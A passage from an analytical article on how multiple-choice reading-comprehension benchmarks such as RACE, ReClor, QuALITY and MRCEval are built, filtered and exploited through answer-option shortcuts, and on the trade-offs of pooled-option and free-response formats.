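| RoBERTa, options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa, no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| Sliding window | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| Crowd workers, no passage | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| Students in a laboratory, whole items | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Questions that all three judges called invalid | 18.3% | 3.4% |

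Word matching barely beats chance on OneStopQA, and RoBERTa keeps only 20% of its above-chance accuracy without the passage, compared with 38% on RACE. RoBERTa scored 87.3% when given only the critical span that the writers marked. Without that span, its score fell to 41.1%, close to its score with no passage, so the answers do depend on the marked text.

The scheme has its own weakness, because RoBERTa still scored 68.8% without the question, eight points more than on RACE. In most items, only one option accurately restates the passage, so a model can often find it by checking the options against the text. This check almost always rules out D, which RoBERTa chose 2.4% of the time.

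The rules also narrow what the test measures, because they exclude arithmetic and questions that need much outside knowledge, and they limit each question to a single paragraph. RoBERTa had only 18 articles to learn the writers' habits from, so a larger benchmark written to the same rules might have more cues than OneStopQA seems to.

Testing questions on people may also miss the shortcuts that models exploit. Without the passage, RoBERTa and the crowd workers guessed the same 18% of the RACE questions correctly, about the overlap expected if their guesses were independent (47.1% × 39.3% = 18.5%).

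### Splitting the test by what the options give away

Yu and colleagues kept every ReClor question and divided the test set into easy and hard parts. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a question as easy only if a model answered it correctly in all four of its options-only runs. The chance of guessing right four times is 0.25⁴ = 0.39%, or about four questions in 1,000. Each of the five models was right all four times on between 200 and 245. This calculation assumes that guesses are independent across runs, but four copies of one pretrained model may well share arbitrary preferences. A model with no useful cue that chose the same option for a question in every run would be right all four times on 25% of questions.

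Agreement between models is better evidence that the cues are real. The five models' lists of easy questions have 1,142 entries in total but only 440 different questions, so on average 2.6 models solved each one.

Larger models trained on the options alone scored 66% to 70% on the easy part and 21% to 25% on the hard part, where chance is 25%. Adding the question left them at chance on the hard part. Part of this gap comes from how the split was made, because the larger models are related to the models used to make it. The split dates from 2020, and a newer model could find cues in the hard part that these five models missed. Repeating the procedure with newer models would take little effort because it requires no new questions.

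### Questions that a hurried reader gets wrong

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, used time pressure to find questions that skimming does not solve. QuALITY has four-option questions on stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. The team hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, and put each question through two checks:

1. Five crowd workers read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage, and 5 more to choose.
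2. Three to five other workers read the whole passage with no time limit, answered, and judged whether the question had one clear answer.

The second check removed 11.6% of the questions and left 6,737. The hard subset contains the 3,360 that most of the hurried workers got wrong. Writers earned a bonus for each question in this subset.

On QuALITY, new readers with unlimited time agreed with the answer key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The best model at the time, fine-tuned on RACE and then on QuALITY, scored 55.4% on the whole test and 46.1% on the hard subset. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the passage scored 26.6%, barely above chance.

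The timed check selects for questions that are slow to answer, but slow questions don't always need more of the text. Workers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions required at least a third of the passage, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. The check also does not remove other shortcuts. A model given only the questions and options scored 43.3%, just 12 points less than with excerpts from the text.

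The procedure is also expensive. It costs $9.10 per question, so a benchmark the size of RACE would cost about $890,000. Five years later, even the filtered version of QuALITY, which excludes questions that models can answer from the question and options alone, is close to solved. Eltahir and colleagues measured 95.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Harder passages do not produce harder questions

A simpler fix would be to choose harder texts. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* by having crowd workers write 4,340 questions on passages from seven sources, ranging from the children's stories in MCTest to the admission-test passages in ReClor. They measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models.

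The gap was largest for the children's stories, at 21.1 points on questions where the human answers agreed, and smaller for ReClor's passages (14.8). Passage length was unrelated to the gap (correlation 0.01). The gap was very slightly smaller for texts with a higher reading grade, perhaps because people also make mistakes on complicated texts.

The source of a passage did affect the kind of question writers asked about it. Technical arguments led them to ask about logic, and stories led them to ask about time and place. Varied passages are therefore useful for getting varied questions, though they won't make a benchmark harder.

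Half of the writers worked with a model called UnifiedQA, which answered each question as they wrote it. They had up to three attempts to write a question it answered incorrectly and earned a bonus if they succeeded.

| Questions on which human answers agreed | Ordinary writing | Writing against UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| UnifiedQA | 75.9% | 29.0% |
| DeBERTa, a stronger model | 91.0% | 76.9% |
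| Average of eight models, without UnifiedQA | 85.2% | 70.5% |

UnifiedQA lost 47 points and the other models about 15, so most of the added difficulty was specific to UnifiedQA, the model the writers were trying to beat. As the writers learned which questions it got wrong, they wrote more "how many" questions and more general ones such as "which of the following is correct?" The benchmark therefore became harder partly because its questions became less varied.

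### Keeping the questions that models fail

A language model can do both the writing and the filtering. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MRCEval*, took items from 11 existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o write missing distractors, and in some cases whole questions. Three small models then answered everything, and a question stayed in if at least one of them got it wrong. The final benchmark has 2,103 questions in 13 categories. Ma's team tested 28 models from early 2025 or before, including these four:

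| Category | Questions | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people, places and things | 132 | 57.5% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Relations between them | 24 | 30.9% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 36.3% |
| Events | 18 | 50.0% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Passage contradicts known facts | 200 | 52.0% | 12.0% | 28.9% | 19.0% |
| Passage lacks the answer | 200 | 27.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% | 64.5% |
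| Passage contradicts itself | 200 | 3.0% | 35.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Common sense | 200 | 45.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| World knowledge | 145 | 30.5% | 47.5% | 32.0% | 37.5% |
| Medical research | 200 | 36.5% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Logic | 184 | 36.9% | 58.2% | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| Arithmetic | 200 | 31.5% | 66.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Several steps | 200 | 22.5% | 81.5% | 69.0% | 92.5% |
| Time | 200 | 31.5% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
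| All | 2,103 | 33.4% | 55.9% | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The fourth category is the most useful against shortcuts because prior knowledge leads to a wrong option. GPT-4o scored 12.0% there, below chance, while the much weaker Mistral 7B scored 52.0%. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised more facts and rely on them.

The low scores elsewhere are harder to interpret, because a filter based on model failure also collects faulty questions. A capable model usually gets a question wrong when the answer key is wrong. Let *f* be the share of faulty questions before filtering, and *p* the accuracy of each of the three judges on sound questions. If the judges err independently, and at least one of them misses every faulty question, the share afterwards is

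*f*′ = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*³)).

If 5.5% of the questions are faulty, as Lai and colleagues found in RACE, judges with 90% accuracy raise the faulty share to 18% of the questions that pass. Judges with 95% accuracy raise it to 29%, because they let fewer sound questions through.

This seems to have happened in MRCEval. GPT-4o's score of 38.2% on relations is impossible with 24 questions but matches 42 correct answers out of 110, and its 46.4% on events matches 13 out of 28. The team reports removing faulty questions from these two categories and from world knowledge, so the published scores apparently predate the clean-up. If so, the clean-up removed 86 of the 110 questions on relations. Among the questions that six strong models all got wrong, the team also found some where GPT-4o had written a wrong answer key, repeated an option or written several correct options.

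### Pooling the options of several questions

A wrong option on RACE only has to look plausible for one question. Eltahir and colleagues make the test harder without writing anything new. They merge the options from several questions on one passage into a single list and ask the model to assign a different option to each question. Four RACE questions give a list of 16 options, which lowers the chance of guessing all four answers from 1 in 256 to 1 in 43,680 (16 × 15 × 14 × 13).

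Adding many more answer options gives a model that relies on ruling out weak distractors much more to rule out, but should not lower its score if it can recognise the right answer.

| Model | RACE, ordinary format | RACE, pooled options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 63.7% |

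Models only seven points apart in the ordinary format are 29 points apart in this one. The longer prompt is probably not the cause. On QuALITY, the team kept the list the same length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from other passages, and every model scored at least as well as in the ordinary format.

Pooling the answer options from a passage's questions works only if no option correctly answers a question it wasn't written for. On RACE, this can fail when a question asks which statement is true, because the correct answers to the passage's other questions may also be true. The researchers use other models to flag such cases.

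The pooled format also doesn't stop models from answering without the passage. Without it, the 11 models lost on average 43% of their accuracy in the ordinary format and 37% in the pooled one, leaving scores of roughly 52% and 48%. Random guessing would give 25% and 6%, so nearly all of the 48% must come from general knowledge, matching options to questions, or memory of the test.

### Removing the options

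Without answer options, a model cannot eliminate choices or compare their wording, and scores usually fall a lot. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models averaged 82.3% on 2,576 medical questions with options and 50.9% without them. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which uses questions about videos, scores were higher with options on every dataset and with every method.

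No study appears to have compared multiple-choice and free answers on RACE or DREAM. The closest is *LongAudioSpan* (2026), which tests listening comprehension, the skill that some of DREAM's dialogues were originally written to test. Five models answered the same items in both formats, and a grader scored each free answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. In 19% of cases the model chose the correct option but gave a poor free answer, and in 6% it gave a good free answer but chose a wrong option. On one item, all five models gave the right answer freely, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the choices. Another 39% of free answers were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

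A computer can grade multiple choice by comparing two letters, but somebody has to read a free-form answer. Pang and colleagues chose multiple choice for QuALITY because the automatic measures of the time, which mostly count words shared with a reference answer, may not reflect an answer's quality. Language models can now grade free-form answers. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that comparing these answers with a reference measures ability more faithfully than letter choice does.

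Model judges also make errors. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) used two OpenAI models to grade 32,640 free answers, and they agreed on 96.6%. When they disagreed, one must have been wrong, so their average error rate is at least 1.7%, and higher if they were sometimes wrong about the same answer. For comparison, the RACE scores of the five models in NVIDIA's June 2026 report are only 1.3 points apart.

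Errors in the answer key also affect free-response scores more than multiple-choice scores. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes an audit that found 19 of 67 question templates defective. Removing them raised scores on computed answers by 6 to 18 points, but multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6. A model that sees the options can still pick the one closest to a wrong key. RACE's faulty questions would therefore distort scores more if the options were removed.

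Many exam questions also don't work without their answer options. "Which of the following is true?" needs its list, and an incomplete sentence such as "The first postage stamp was made ..." has several true endings. A grader whose reference answer is "in England" would mark the equally true "in 1840" wrong. Removing the options doesn't stop a model from answering from prior knowledge either.
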